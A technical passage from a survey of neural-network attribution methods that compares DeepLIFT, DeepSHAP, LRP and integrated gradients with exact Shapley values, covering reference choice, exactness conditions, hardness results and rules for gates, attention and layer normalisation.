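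A black pixel does not differ from a black reference, so by definition it must get a score of 0. The experiment shows how much this bias can matter in a picture, although the judgement that the dark pixels should have scored higher is based on viewing three images chosen for their black objects.

The choice of references is less obvious for medical data. Chen and colleagues trained a network on NHANES I, a US health survey, to predict death within 15 years, and explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. When they compared him with 1,000 people from the whole survey, his age and gender dominated the explanation. When they compared him with 1,000 men over 60, gender contributed nothing, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. Both explanations are correct for their comparison group, but an epidemiologist would probably want to compare him with other older men.

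To choose such groups automatically, Chen and colleagues recommend clustering the data by features that people cannot change, such as age and gender, and using the cluster closest to the person as the reference set. They tested this on 1,137 older men by replacing each man's highest-scoring features with the average for the group and measuring how the prediction changed. Scores computed against the group predicted these changes much better than scores computed against everyone. However, the test favours the group scores because the replacement values also came from the group.

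In network security, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, take the reference from the model's decision boundary. For a class $c$ with logit $s_c$ and decision threshold $\tau_c$, they search a subset $\mathcal{D}_c$ of the training records for

$$b_c = \arg\min_{z \in \mathcal{D}_c}\,\lvert s_c(z) - \tau_c\rvert.$$

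If the user explains the same logit, completeness makes the scores add up to roughly the logit's distance from the threshold, so they show what moved a record away from a borderline case. The reference is also a real record, unlike a vector of zeros, which may describe traffic that cannot exist.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared this reference with zeros in DeepLIFT's Rescale rule on four intrusion-detection datasets. With the new reference, the average correlation between the scores and the changes in output after replacing top-ranked features rose from 0.51 to 0.54, a small gain reported without uncertainty estimates. The scores were also more stable when an attacker slightly altered the records and a repair step then made them follow the network protocol again. But even with a real reference, the mixed inputs are not real records. A single record near the boundary may also be unusual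 in other ways, though averaging over several such records would reduce this problem.

### Speed and ablation tests

The main alternatives to DeepSHAP for a chain of different models only need to run the whole chain. IME and KernelSHAP estimate Shapley values from sampled mixed inputs, KernelSHAP by fitting a weighted regression to the outputs. LIME also fits a regression, but its weights do not generally produce Shapley values. Chen and colleagues compared all three with DeepSHAP by *ablation*, which meant replacing the highest- or lowest-scoring features with average values and measuring how the output changed.

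| What they explained | Speed of DeepSHAP | Ablation result for DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| A digit network feeding a tree model | About 10 times as fast as the others | Better than KernelSHAP and LIME, similar to IME |
| The loss of a tree model for mortality | About 100 times as fast | Close to the best for positive scores, best for negative scores |
| The simulated lending chain | Several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP and IME, about 10 times as fast as LIME | Close to the best, much better than LIME |

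DeepSHAP's speed advantage depends on how many samples the other methods use. In the digit experiment each of them used 100,000, and fewer samples would have made them faster but noisier. IME's estimates approach the exact Shapley values as the number of samples grows, while DeepSHAP's error remains. DeepSHAP can still do better when the other methods use a limited number of samples. In a 2019 test on simulated data with 60 features, Chen and colleagues found that it did slightly better than IME with 4,000 samples and KernelSHAP with 2,000, and they suspect that sampling noise was part of the reason.

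Ablation tests whether features with high scores affect the model's output, and it needs no correct answer to compare with. Like the pixel-erasing test, it can't measure how close the scores are to Shapley values, because it depends mostly on the ranking and uses few of the mixed inputs. For the threshold unit at $(3, 1)$, replacing either feature with 0 brings the output to 0, so ablation can't distinguish DeepSHAP's scores of 0.75 and 0.25 from the exact Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5. It can also miss features that matter, since replacing either input alone doesn't change the output in the saturation example.

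El-Mahmoud and colleagues point out that replacing a single feature with its mean can also break the relations between features, for example by making the shortest packet in a connection longer than the average packet. The test then measures how the model responds to an impossible record.

Chen and colleagues warn that DeepSHAP does not guarantee all the properties of exact Shapley values. Its scores depend on how the network is built, as Rescale's do. They consider it better suited to debugging models and finding leads for further research. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running a method that guarantees these properties to completion, or using a model that people can interpret directly. They make an exception for credit scores from several companies because they consider neither option feasible there. But loan decisions are also high-stakes, so a rejected applicant could receive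 an approximate explanation where Chen and colleagues would otherwise advise an exact one.

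## When one-pass scores equal exact Shapley values

One-pass methods can agree with each other and still disagree with the Shapley values. Since Shapley values depend on the output at every mixed input, matching them usually requires the network to be linear on all of those inputs. (Linear here includes affine functions.)

### Linear at the input, along the line, and on all mixed inputs

The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 1)$ shows why it matters where a network is linear. With an input of $(3, 2)$ and a reference of zeros, its pre-activation is 2 at the input and 1 at the reference, so the unit is active everywhere on the straight line between them.

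Gradient times input equals epsilon-LRP whenever the network is linear near the input. Every ReLU network is linear near an input unless some pre-activation there is exactly 0. In the example, both methods give attributions of 3 and −2.

If no ReLU changes state on the straight line between the reference and the input, the network is linear along that line and every Rescale ratio equals its unit's slope. Rescale and integrated gradients then both return the gradient times the input difference, which is again 3 and −2. These scores add up to 1, the correct output difference.

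They still differ from the Shapley values, although checking only the line and the total would not reveal this. At the mixed input $(0, 2)$, which is not on the line, the pre-activation is −1 and the unit switches off. The outputs at $(0,0)$, $(3,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(3,2)$ are 1, 4, 0 and 2, so the exact Shapley values are 2.5 and −1.5.

### The proof for linear networks

Suppose that every ReLU is either active at all mixed inputs or inactive at all of them, with no pre-activation equal to 0. The diagonal matrices $D_1, \dots, D_L$ that record the states of the $L$ hidden layers are then the same at every mixed input $z$, and

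$$f(z) = u^\top D_L W_L \cdots D_1 W_1 z + c = \sum_i w_i z_i + c.$$

1. **Shapley values.** Switching feature $i$ changes the output by the same amount in every order, so $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - x'_i)$.
2. **Gradient times input and epsilon-LRP.** The gradient at $x$ is $w$, so both methods return $w_i x_i$. This equals $\phi_i$ if the reference is zero. For any other reference, the user has to multiply the gradient by $x_i - x'_i$ instead.
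3. **Rescale.** The ratio is 1 at every active unit and 0 at every inactive one. These are the entries of the matrices $D$, so the backward pass returns $w_i$, and multiplying by $x_i - x'_i$ gives $\phi_i$. DeepSHAP gives the same result if the network has no component like max-pooling.
4. **RevealCancel with one hidden layer.** The rule evaluates each unit at $z' + \Delta z^+$ and $z' + \Delta z^-$. These are the unit's pre-activations at two mixed inputs, so the unit stays in the same state and both ratios equal its slope.

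RevealCancel needs a stronger condition in deeper networks. Take

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2 + 2),\quad h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 + 1),\quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 + 1)$$

at $(1, 1)$ with a reference of zeros. All three units are active at all four mixed inputs, where $f = x_2 - x_1 + 2$. The Shapley values are −1 and 1, and Rescale returns them. RevealCancel returns −0.83 and 0.83, because it evaluates the last unit with $h_1$ at its reference value of 1 and $h_2$ at its actual value of 4. That gives a pre-activation of −1, which no mixed input can produce.

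DeepSHAP can make the same mistake at a max-pooling unit. For $\max(x_1 + 2x_2 + 2,\ 2x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, the first term is larger at every mixed input, so the Shapley values are 1 and 2. DeepSHAP gives 1.17 and 1.83 because it also evaluates the maximum with the second term at its actual value and the first at its reference value.

The condition has to apply to the units, because one-pass scores can differ from Shapley values even when the output looks linear on the mixed inputs. For example, with input $(3, 1)$ and a zero reference, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 3x_2 - 5)$ outputs 0 at all four mixed inputs. Each unit switches on only at the full input, where the two units' outputs cancel. Both Shapley values are therefore 0, but Rescale gives 0.25 and −0.25, and gradient times input gives 0 and −2.

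Checking the condition doesn't require evaluating all $2^n$ mixed inputs. The pre-activation of a first-layer unit ranges from $z' + \Delta z^-$ to $z' + \Delta z^+$. Interval bound propagation, one of the simplest bounding techniques that Boetius and colleagues describe, carries these ranges through the later layers. To find the lower end of a unit's range, it multiplies positive weights by the lower ends of the incoming ranges and negative weights by the upper ends. For the upper end, it does the reverse.

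If no unit's range includes 0, Rescale and RevealCancel are both exact. This holds for RevealCancel because the ranges let the hidden units vary independently, so they cover the impossible combinations that RevealCancel evaluates. The check can fail even when the scores are exact. In the example with $h_1$ and $h_2$, the last unit gets a range from −1 to 5, which includes 0, although its true range is 1 to 3. Large trained networks will probably fail the check for most inputs, since a single unit that might switch state makes it fail.

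### Exact scores without linearity

Rescale is also exact for some networks that are far from linear. If each hidden unit depends on a single feature and the output adds up the units, the network is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_i q_i(x_i) + c$. Switching feature $i$ from $x'_i$ to $x_i$ then always changes the output by $q_i(x_i) - q_i(x'_i)$, which is therefore the feature's Shapley value.

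For a unit $g(wx_i + b)$ with output weight $u$, Rescale gives

$$u\,\frac{g(z) - g(z')}{w\,\Delta x_i}\,w\,\Delta x_i = u\,[g(z) - g(z')].$$

Summing this over the units that depend on feature $i$ gives $q_i(x_i) - q_i(x'_i)$, for any activation function. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 2)$ at $(3, 4)$ has Shapley values of 2 and 4 against a zero reference, and Rescale returns both. Gradient times input returns 3 and 8, because it applies each function's slope at the input to the whole range from zero, including the flat part below the threshold.

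The result also holds if each feature has its own deep subnetwork, because completeness then requires the whole change in a subnetwork's output to be attributed to its only feature.

### Why the chain fails at a threshold

Networks usually combine features inside a nonlinear unit, where DeepLIFT can be inexact even when it handles each component exactly. The smallest case is the threshold unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3)$ at $(3, 1)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$. The sum rises from −3 to 1, and its exact Shapley values are 3 and 1. The ReLU has only one input, which gets the whole output change of 1. DeepLIFT turns this into a multiplier of $1/4$ and applies it to 3 and 1, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. The exact Shapley values for the whole unit are 0.5 each, because the output stays at 0 unless both features change.

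Chen and colleagues describe passing the nonlinear part's attribution back linearly as "clearly an approximation", which they accept for the sake of speed and completeness. The approximation replaces the ReLU with the straight line through its values at the reference and the input. The scores are the exact Shapley values of the resulting linear function, and the table compares its outputs with those of the real unit:

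| Method | Output at (0, 0) | At (3, 0) | At (0, 1) | At (3, 1) | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, epsilon-LRP | −3 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 3, 1 |
| Rescale, RevealCancel | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Exact Shapley values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Gradient times input extrapolates from the slope at the input, which gives the wrong output even at the reference. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule matches the output at both the input and the reference, but it treats each feature as if it would change the output on its own. The RevealCancel rule does the same here because both terms are positive.

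The same view gives an error bound for Rescale in any network. Replace every activation function with its straight line, call the resulting linear function $\hat f$, and let $e(S)$ be $f - \hat f$ at the mixed input for $S$. Shapley values are linear, so

$$\phi_i(f) - \phi_i(\hat f) = \phi_i(e), \qquad |\phi_i(e)| \le \max_S e(S) - \min_S e(S).$$

The inequality holds because $\phi_i(e)$ is an average of differences between two values of $e$. In the example, $e$ is 0, −0.75, −0.25 and 0, so the bound is 0.75, while the actual error is 0.25 for each feature. Computing the bound exactly would again require evaluating the network on all the mixed inputs, but the bound shows that Rescale is nearly exact whenever the network is nearly linear in this sense.

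### The same function with different wiring

Replacing each activation function separately is also why Rescale gave different scores for two ways of computing a maximum. Another pair of networks shows where the difference arises:

$$f_A = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr), \qquad f_B = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

If $x_1 \ge 1$, both equal $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$. If $x_1 < 1$, the outer ReLU receives nothing positive in either network, so both output 0. They are the same function, and no test of their outputs could tell them apart. At $(3, 1)$ with a zero reference, the scores are:

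| Method | Network $f_A$ | Network $f_B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, epsilon-LRP | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Rescale | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| RevealCancel | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |

In $f_A$, the outer pre-activation rises from −1 to 1, so the outer ratio is $1/2$ and scales the contributions of both features. In $f_B$, the threshold is inside the first unit, whose ratio is $2/3$. The outer ratio is 1, so $x_2$ keeps its full contribution of −1.

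Rescale lacks *implementation invariance*, the property that networks computing the same function get the same attributions. Shapley values have this property, and so do gradients wherever they exist. Invariance does not make scores accurate, however, since gradient times input gives both networks the same wrong scores.

RevealCancel happens to match the exact Shapley values for both networks because the outer unit has one positive and one negative term. In general, it can give different scores for networks that compute the same function. For non-negative inputs, the earlier network with $h_1$ and $h_2$ computes the same function as the single unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 + 2)$, but RevealCancel gives −1 and 1 for the single unit and −0.83 and 0.83 for the deeper network.

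### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues introduced a property called *Sensitivity-n* to test how well attributions predict the effect of removing several features. A method satisfies it if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features,

$$\sum_{i \in S} R_i = f(x) - f(x_{S \to 0}),$$

where $R_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$ and $x_{S \to 0}$ is the input with the features in $S$ set to 0. If $n$ is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero reference. At $n = 1$, Occlusion-1 satisfies it by construction, since it sets one feature at a time to 0 and records the drop in output.

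A handwritten zero shows why $n$ matters. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty centre of the digit, and Occlusion-1 did not. Ancona and colleagues removed pixels in order of their scores. Removing them in the Occlusion-1 order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated-gradients order had the larger effect. They suggest that background pixels hardly matter individually but do matter when many are considered together.

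Their Proposition 4 states that gradient times input, epsilon-LRP, Rescale, integrated gradients and Occlusion-1 all satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$ if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, in which case they give the same scores. For a linear model with weights $a_i$, every method gives feature $i$ the score $a_i x_i$, and the scores of any set of features sum to the change in output when that set is removed. For a nonlinear model, the proof uses two features whose joint removal changes the output by something other than the sum of their separate effects, so one score per feature can't match both the single removals and the joint removal.

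That argument assumes that features interact, but a nonlinear model may have no interactions. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ is nonlinear, yet all five methods satisfy Sensitivity-n on it for every $n$. Rescale also satisfies Sensitivity-n for every $n$ on any sum of units that each depend on one feature. The "only if" half therefore rules out interactions between features, but not all nonlinearity.

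Scores that satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$ must be exact Shapley values for a zero reference. Comparing the equation for a set of features with the equation for the same set plus feature $i$ shows that switching $i$ always changes the output by $R_i$, so the average change over all orders, which is the Shapley value, is also $R_i$. However, exact Shapley values don't always satisfy Sensitivity-n. Removing $x_1$ from the threshold unit at $(3, 1)$ lowers the output by 1, but the exact Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0.5. A low result on this test therefore doesn't show that scores are far from the Shapley values.

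Since real networks rarely satisfy the property, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method came. For a given input and $n$, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features, replaced the features in each set with 0, and recorded the change in output. They then computed the Pearson correlation between these changes and the sets' total attributions. They varied $n$ from 1 to about 80% of the features and averaged the correlations over 1,000 inputs per dataset. The networks included digit classifiers with four activation functions, a small and a large image classifier, and two classifiers of film reviews.

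In every experiment, the correlation for Occlusion-1 fell steadily as $n$ grew. On the large image classifier, Inception V3, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of an effect. The test uses Pearson correlation, which does not depend on scale, so scores ten times too large would get the same result as correct ones.

One of the film-review classifiers was the nearly linear network from earlier, on which all the methods agreed. It turned each of the 5,000 most frequent words into 32 numbers and fed them to a single layer of 250 ReLUs. The correlation was at its maximum for almost every $n$, which suggests that each word contributed independently. The network matched the 87.3% test accuracy of a recurrent network trained on the same reviews, so being nearly linear did not lower its accuracy on this task. On a network like this, even the method that needs the least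 computation should come close to the Shapley values.

### What hardness results imply for fast methods

If the standard conjectures of complexity theory hold, no fast method can be exact for all networks. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for independent features, computing Shapley values that average over a distribution of inputs is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to polynomial factors. One direction of this equivalence holds because the attributions add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output, so subtracting their sum from $f(x)$ gives the average.

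The average is easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees. For logistic regression, which is a single sigmoid unit, and for networks of sigmoid units, it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. This result applies to the predicted probability. The logit of a logistic regression is a weighted sum of the features, so its exact Shapley values take one multiplication per feature.

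Using a single reference removes the need to average over references, but computing exact Shapley values is still hard for sigmoid and recurrent ReLU networks. Marzouk and colleagues derive this result from weighted voting, where each player has a number of votes and a motion passes if the votes in favour reach a quota. Deciding whether a player is a dummy, meaning that their votes never change the result, is coNP-complete. They build networks that reproduce the votes on mixed inputs, which take some features from the input and the rest from the reference, so that a feature's Shapley value shows whether the corresponding player is a dummy.

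Two ordinary ReLUs are enough for such a vote if the numbers of votes are whole. With votes of 2, 2 and 1 and a quota of 4, the network is

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 - 3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 - 4).$$

For inputs of 0 and 1, the network outputs 1 if the motion passes and 0 if it fails. The motion passes only if the first two players both vote for it, and the third player's vote never changes the result. The exact Shapley values at $(1, 1, 1)$, with a baseline of zeros, are therefore 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Rescale and RevealCancel give 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, in proportion to the number of votes each player holds. Gradient times input gives 0 to all three because the slopes of the two units cancel.

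Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time method must therefore give inexact Shapley values for some networks of this kind. It can't even guarantee a fixed relative error, because that would distinguish a Shapley value of 0 from a small positive one. Random sampling can still keep the absolute error small. In a vote, a player changes the outcome by 0 or 1 in each random order, so averaging over 10,000 orders gives a standard error of at most 0.005. Rescale's error of 0.2 for the third player is much larger than that, so the hardness result doesn't explain it.

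*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) shows that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard for binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1, even with one hidden layer. If the width stays below a fixed limit, the computation takes polynomial time at any depth. The two-ReLU vote doesn't contradict this, because it is hard only when the numbers of votes can be very large, and binarized weights can't store such numbers.

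Boetius and colleagues show that computing exact Shapley values for a particular network can be much easier than the worst case. They divided an image of a digit into 64 blocks, which gives more than $10^{19}$ mixed inputs, and computed the exact values in 34 seconds. Their algorithm did this by detecting that the output was constant over large groups of mixed inputs. On tabular data, it found exact values for up to 25 features, but it found no tight bounds for three datasets with fewer than 60 features. On one dataset, it took 25 seconds for a ReLU network and 670 seconds for a tanh network, as expected of a method that benefits from linear regions.

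Another approach is to change the network instead of the attribution method. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) presents an architecture that computes exact Shapley values in a single forward pass, but this doesn't help explain an existing network.

### Equivalences and their conditions

The table covers networks in which no unit multiplies two signals. "Identity" means that the equality holds at every input that meets the conditions, even if the network is nonlinear.

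| Equality | Conditions | Identity or linearity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input = epsilon-LRP | ReLUs; negligible $\epsilon$; biases in the denominators; linear output; max-pooling sends everything to the winner | Identity |
| Epsilon-LRP = Rescale | Zero reference; no biases; $g(0) = 0$; negligible $\epsilon$ | Identity |
| Gradient times input = Rescale | Zero reference; no biases; ReLUs | Identity |
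| Gradient times input = Rescale = integrated gradients | Zero reference; biases allowed; no ReLU changes state between reference and input | Linear along the line |
| Rescale = integrated gradients | One hidden layer; linear output | Identity |
| RevealCancel = Rescale | All terms at each unit have the same sign | Identity |
| DeepSHAP = Rescale | One reference; no nonlinear component with several inputs; same treatment of zero differences | Identity |
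| Average of exact single-reference values = interventional Shapley values | Same set of references | Identity |
| RevealCancel = Shapley values | One hidden layer; linear output; at most one positive and one negative term at each unit | Identity |
| Rescale = Shapley values | Each hidden unit depends on one feature; the output sums the units | Identity, but features must not interact |
| Rescale = Shapley values | No ReLU changes state on any mixed input | Linear on all mixed inputs |
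| RevealCancel = Shapley values | As in the row above, and also at the combinations of hidden values that the rule evaluates | Linear on all mixed inputs and those combinations |
| Gradient times input = epsilon-LRP = Shapley values | Zero reference; conditions of the first row; no ReLU changes state on any mixed input | Linear on all mixed inputs |

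## Units that multiply: gates, attention and normalisation

The rules so far apply to weighted sums, functions of a single input and maxima. Many networks also multiply two signals that both depend on the input. In some recurrent networks, a stored value is multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1, which controls how much of it is kept. In a transformer, an attention weight multiplies the information from another token. Such a product is not linear in any region around the input, so one-pass methods can get even the total attribution wrong.

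### The Shapley value of a product

For $f = x_1x_2$ at $(2, 3)$ with a reference of zeros, the derivative with respect to each factor is the other factor, so gradient times input gives $2 \times 3 = 6$ and $3 \times 2 = 6$. The scores add up to 12, twice the output, because each factor gets credit for the whole product. The exact Shapley values are 3 and 3, since the product stays at 0 until both factors are present.

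With $(1, 1)$ as the reference, the outputs at the four mixed inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 6. The first factor adds 1 if it switches first and 3 if it switches second, which averages to 2. The second factor adds 2 or 4, which averages to 3.

The same steps work for any product $ab$ whose factors change from $a'$ and $b'$ to $a$ and $b$. If $a$ switches first, the other factor is still at $b'$ and the product changes by $b'\,\Delta a$. If $a$ switches second, the change is $b\,\Delta a$. Averaging gives the two-factor rule:

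$$\phi_a = \Delta a\,\frac{b + b'}{2}, \qquad \phi_b = \Delta b\,\frac{a + a'}{2}.$$

For a product $ab$ with reference values $a'$ and $b'$, each factor's score is its own change times the average of the other factor's two values. Adding the two scores cancels the cross terms and leaves $ab - a'b'$, so completeness holds. The DeepLIFT multiplier for $a$ is therefore $(b+b')/2$, where ordinary backpropagation would use $b$. DeepLIFT already stores both values, so the rule needs no extra passes.

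The rule is still exact if each factor is a weighted sum of features plus a constant. Such a product expands into only constants, single features, squares and products of two features, and the rule divides each of these correctly. For $(x_1 + x_2)\,x_2$ at $(2, 3)$ with a zero reference, the factors are 5 and 3, so their multipliers are 1.5 and 2.5. Feature $x_1$ gets $2 \times 1.5 = 3$, and $x_2$ gets $3 \times 1.5 + 3 \times 2.5 = 12$, which are the exact Shapley values.

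In chains of products, however, the scores again depend on how the network is built. At $(2, 3, 4)$ with a zero reference, the rule gives $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ scores of 12, 6 and 6 for $x_1(x_2x_3)$, but 6, 6 and 12 for $(x_1x_2)x_3$. The exact Shapley values are 8 each in both cases.

### Rescale and the LSTM result

Ancona and colleagues apply the Rescale ratio at activation functions and leave all other gradients unchanged, including those of products. They point out that this breaks completeness, using the function

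$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

At $(3, 2)$ both units output 2, so $h = 4$. With a zero reference, the first unit's pre-activation rises from −1 to 2, so its ratio is $2/3$, and the second unit's ratio is 1. The ordinary gradient of the product with respect to each unit is 2. Rescale therefore gives $x_1$ a score of $3 \times 2/3 \times 2 = 4$ and $x_2$ a score of $2 \times 1 \times 2 = 4$.

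| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Rescale, ordinary product gradients | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.67 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Rescale with the two-factor rule | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The two-factor rule is exact here because each factor depends on a different single feature. Integrated gradients' attributions have the correct sum, but $x_1$ receives twice as much as $x_2$, although neither feature has any effect without the other.

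Errors of this kind accumulate in a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time. At word $t$ it updates its memory $c_t$ and its output $h_t$ by

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\tanh(c_t).$$

The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are sigmoid units, and $\tilde c_t$ is the new content. All four depend on the current word and the previous output. Stored information from an early word is multiplied by another forget gate $f_t$ at every later word. After ten gates, the result is a product of eleven factors, the stored value and the ten gate values. Multiplying each factor by its gradient then gives attributions that sum to eleven times the result.

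Ancona and colleagues trained an LSTM with 64 units to classify film reviews of up to 500 words. This is the recurrent network mentioned earlier, on which Rescale and integrated gradients diverged. Rescale failed to produce meaningful scores for it, and they advise against using this form of DeepLIFT on networks with multiplicative units. They didn't try a different rule for the products, so the result is evidence against using ordinary gradients for products more than against the Rescale ratio.

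### Three repairs for a gate

The LRP literature has two fixes for the product of a gate $g$ and a signal $s$. One gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. Arras and colleagues trace this rule to work on recurrent networks that Arras co-authored in 2017 and 2019. The other fix gives half the relevance to each factor. A similar rule appeared in 2019 for modified LSTMs. The two-factor rule is a third option, but it needs a reference run, which LRP doesn't have.

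Suppose a gate has a value of 0.9 and a signal has a value of 10, so the output is 9. The first repair gives the signal 9 and the gate 0, and halving gives each 4.5. If the signal's reference is 0, the exact Shapley values depend on the gate's reference:

| Gate at the reference | Shapley value of the signal | Shapley value of the gate | Repair that matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | All to the signal |
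| 0.5 | 7 | 2 | Neither |
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Halving |

Giving everything to the signal is therefore exact if the gate doesn't change, but it ignores any contribution from the gate opening or closing. Halving is exact if both factors are 0 at the reference, but it ignores how far each factor moved. A sigmoid gate whose pre-activation is 0 at the reference has a value of 0.5 there, so neither repair is exact when the gate changes. The two-factor rule matches all three rows.

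Arras and colleagues show that LRP with special rules for products can be written as a modified chain rule, without custom code, because the method they use for activation functions also works for products. Ancona and colleagues had thought that such rules would make this impossible. To give all the relevance to the signal $s$, a programmer marks the gate $g$ as a constant in the backward pass. To split the relevance equally between them, the programmer replaces $gs$ with $0.5\,gs + [0.5\,gs]$ and marks the bracketed term as a constant, which halves each factor's gradient.

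### Attention weights and softmax

Attention combines several of these difficulties. An attention head computes three lists of numbers for every token, called its query, key and value, each of which is a linear function of the token's current representation. The output at token $t$ is

$$o_t = \sum_s A_{ts}\,v_s, \qquad A_{ts} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key. The softmax turns the scores for all tokens $s$ into positive weights that add up to 1. There is a product of queries and keys, then a softmax, then a product of weights and values.

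Ali, Schnake and others proposed in 2022 to treat the attention weights as constants, which is the rule that gives everything to the signal. Achtibat and others proposed AttnLRP in 2024, which halves the relevance at each product and so assigns some to the attention weights. To pass this part back through the softmax, AttnLRP uses gradient times input. If $z_i$ is the score that enters the softmax for token $i$, and $R_{A_i}$ is the relevance of its attention weight, the rule is

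$$R_{z_i} = z_i\Bigl(R_{A_i} - A_i\sum_j R_{A_j}\Bigr).$$

The gate example also describes a small attention head. Suppose the head attends to two tokens, with scores of 2.2 and 0 and values of 10 and 0. The softmax gives the first token a weight of about 0.9, so the output is about 9. At a reference where both scores and both values are 0, each weight is 0.5.

| Method | Value | Score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
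| Gradient times input | 9 | 1.98 | 10.98 |
| Attention weights as constants | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| AttnLRP | 4.5 | 0.99 | 5.49 |
| Two-factor rule, with Rescale at the softmax | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Exact Shapley values | 7 | 2 | 9 |

AttnLRP leaves 3.51 of the output unattributed at the softmax. Arras and colleagues justify this by comparing the softmax to a layer with a bias, since softmax outputs are positive even when all the inputs are 0. But when attributions are measured against a reference, part of the missing amount belongs to the features.

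Rescale can handle the softmax in this example because only one score changes. With more tokens, every weight depends on every score, so Rescale no longer applies. RevealCancel doesn't help either, because nobody had extended it to transformers when Dejl and colleagues reviewed it.

Which repair comes closer to the Shapley value depends on how far the attention weights move from their reference values, and this can vary between heads in the same model. Suppose the reference gives 100 tokens equal scores, so that each has a weight of 0.01. If a head then puts a weight of 0.99 on one token, the two-factor multiplier for that token's value is $(0.99 + 0.01)/2 = 0.5$, about half the weight. If the head's weights stay nearly equal, the multiplier is close to the weight itself, so treating the weight as a constant is nearly exact.

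Treating attention weights as constant also hides the input's effect on them. Suppose a head attends to two values, 10 and 0, and the actual sentence differs from the reference only in the word that supplies the query. If that word raises the weight on the 10 from 0.1 to 0.9, the head's output rises from 1 to 9, and the word's Shapley value is 8. With constant weights, no signal passes from the output back to the query, so the word gets 0. The values didn't change either, so the scores account for none of the increase. The heatmap can show which words supplied information, but not which words determined the attention weights.

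### Layer normalisation

Transformers repeatedly normalise each token's list of numbers. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the list and divides by its standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by 0. Without $\varepsilon$, multiplying the whole list by a positive number $t$ leaves the result unchanged. The derivative with respect to $t$ is therefore 0, and at $t = 1$ this derivative equals

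$$\sum_k x_k\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LN}(x)_i}{\partial x_k} = 0.$$

The gradient-times-input scores of a normalised entry add up to 0, whatever its value. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024), a paper on gradient methods for image transformers, proves this for $\varepsilon$ approaching 0.

Ali and others repair this by treating the standard deviation as a constant, which leaves a linear layer. The list $(4, 1, 1)$ shows the effect. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1.41, so the first normalised entry is also 1.41. The scores for that entry, with a reference of zeros, are:

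| Method | First number | Second | Third | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation as a constant | 1.89 | −0.24 | −0.24 | 1.41 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2.11 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 1.41 |

The gradient is zero because the normalised entry has reached its maximum for a list of three numbers. The list $(400, 1, 1)$ would give the same output, so this is another form of saturation. The repair restores the total and gives values fairly close to the exact ones.

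Treating the denominator as a constant ignores its effect on the result. A negative score for a denominator can be correct, although Mehri and colleagues write that ordinary gradients send "counterproductive negative signals" to denominators. For $x_1/x_2$ at $(6, 3)$ with reference $(0, 1)$, the exact Shapley values are 4 and −2, and the second is negative because increasing the denominator shrinks the result. Holding the denominator constant gives 2 and 0.

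### Gated feed-forward layers

The feed-forward layers of many recent language models multiply two branches, each computed from the same input $x$:

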